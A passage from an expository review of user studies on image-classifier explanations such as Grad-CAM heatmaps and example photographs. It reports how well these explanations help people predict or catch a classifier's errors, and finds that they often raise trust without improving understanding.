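Yang and colleagues call people's expectation that a classifier will judge an image as they do "belief projection". It was strongest for familiar objects. People who could easily tell a barn from a flagpole assumed that the classifier could too, so they were especially bad at predicting its mistakes on photographs of familiar objects.

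Explanations helped people predict the classifier's wrong answers, but people still did so less than half the time, even though the examples and heatmaps were designed to point to those answers. People also became more suspicious of the classifier, so they made fewer correct predictions when it was right.

The overall effect depends on how often the classifier errs. With explanations, people's predictions were 11.44 points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and 6.36 points less accurate when it was right. If these rates stayed the same, people would make fewer correct predictions overall with explanations for any classifier that is right more than about 64 percent of the time. An analyst might accept that loss if missed errors are especially harmful, but a single accuracy figure would not show this tradeoff.

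Across all 631 participants, the heatmaps in the explanation improved predictions when the classifier was wrong and worsened them when it was right. They could show that the classifier relied on odd evidence, such as by giving more weight to a weathervane than to the barn beneath it. Helpful examples, the other part of the explanation, led to better predictions than random examples only when the classifier was right, and mainly for unfamiliar categories. They may have taught people how two breeds of terrier differ, for instance. Taken together, helpful and random examples did not significantly improve predictions compared with showing no examples.

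### Guessing the wrong label

Heatmaps did worse in a test that used only errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers a photograph with its correct label and told them that a computer had misidentified it. The workers had to guess the computer's label from five options, and the other four were random. In one condition, workers also saw five heatmaps made with three methods, including Grad-CAM.

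In the first experiment, workers chose the right label 73 percent of the time with heatmaps and 81 percent without them. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63 percent compared with 73 percent without them.

Shen and Huang sorted the classifier's errors by their likely cause. In the second experiment, the heatmaps reduced participants' accuracy most when the classifier had confused things that look alike (from 84 to 66 percent) or had relied on the background (from 59 to 41 percent). When the classifier had apparently based its answer on only part of an object or on a different object, accuracy rose by a few points, but not significantly.

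The design partly explains this result, because with four random alternatives a worker could often find the classifier's wrong label by choosing the option that looked most like the object. Five heatmaps, some of which blacked out large parts of the photograph, may have distracted people from this method. The study shows that people can predict errors well without knowing anything specific about the classifier. One well-chosen heatmap might still help with harder alternatives.

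Yang and colleagues' participants had to consider that the classifier might be wrong, whereas Shen and Huang told their participants that it was. If heatmaps help mainly by making people suspicious of the classifier, they can't help people who already know about the error.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a decision closer to an analyst's work. People saw a photograph with the label and confidence that the ResNet-34 network had given it, and decided whether the label was correct. About half of the main study's 320 participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged dog breeds.

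Some participants saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label. The test contained equal numbers of correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial photographs. The researchers had altered the adversarial photographs slightly to cause an error.

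| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Most noticeable object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the map of the noticeable object, and their results with the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation.

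The reversal probably depends on what people already know. If the network labels a parrot of another species "lorikeet", almost anyone can see the difference from three photographs of lorikeets. When it confuses two breeds of terrier, however, the photographs look much like the dog being classified, and a person who doesn't know the breeds may conclude that the label is right.

Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, people's accuracy then reached up to 88.77 percent with heatmaps, compared with 84.79 percent with confidence alone and 80.79 percent for an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. But people also did better with the heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier than with confidence alone, so the benefit can't have come only from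 learning what the classifier had used. Such a heatmap might draw attention to the object the label refers to. On dog breeds, people did worse than the automatic rule with or without heatmaps.

Common automatic scores, which measure a heatmap's overlap with a box around the object, correlated poorly with people's accuracy in this task. Developers who choose a method by such a score may therefore pick one that doesn't help users. In experiments with 1,150 participants, Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) found that the usefulness of individual heatmap methods varied widely across three realistic scenarios, so success in one scenario is a poor basis for choosing a method for another.

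### How a convincing explanation hides an error

Predictability, trust and task success can each be high for different reasons. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, and the VQA model answers "loading" when a photograph of trucks contains yellow lines and "parking" when it does not.

| What the trucks are doing | Yellow lines | Photographs | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Yes | 70 | Loading |
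| Parking | No | 20 | Parking |
| Loading | No | 5 | Parking |
| Parking | Yes | 5 | Loading |

A user who believes that the model looks for crates will expect it to be right every time, and so will predict 90 of its 100 answers but none of its ten errors. A user who knows about the yellow lines will predict all 100. If the task is to say what the trucks are doing, both users can succeed every time by looking at the photographs themselves, so their task scores would not show which of them understands the model. Ratings of trust would not show it either. Their overall prediction scores would differ by only ten points, but on the ten errors alone the first user would score zero and the second 100 percent.

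A test therefore needs to report right and wrong answers separately. Success at a different task, as in the bird-teaching study, is weak evidence that people understand the system. Clear steps, as in the module-network study, are also weak evidence.

Explanations can increase users' trust without improving their understanding, because most methods build an explanation from the answer the system has already chosen. As with the bird sentences, the explanation of a wrong answer can therefore fit the photograph as well as the explanation of a correct one, and a user who finds it convincing has another reason to accept the error.

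*HIVE* (2021) found this pattern in studies with nearly 1,000 participants, using explanations from Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other image classification systems designed to be interpretable. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and people could not use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the cooking-video study with students, explanations also raised confidence but not accuracy.

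*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how *HIVE* tested networks like ProtoPNet. Participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, though people's opinions of such qualities differ greatly. The display also grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values that the network uses to reach its decision. Users might have been more doubtful if they had seen that the wrong species scored only slightly higher than the right one. The objection weakens the findings about prototype networks, but it doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which has no prototypes or similarity values.
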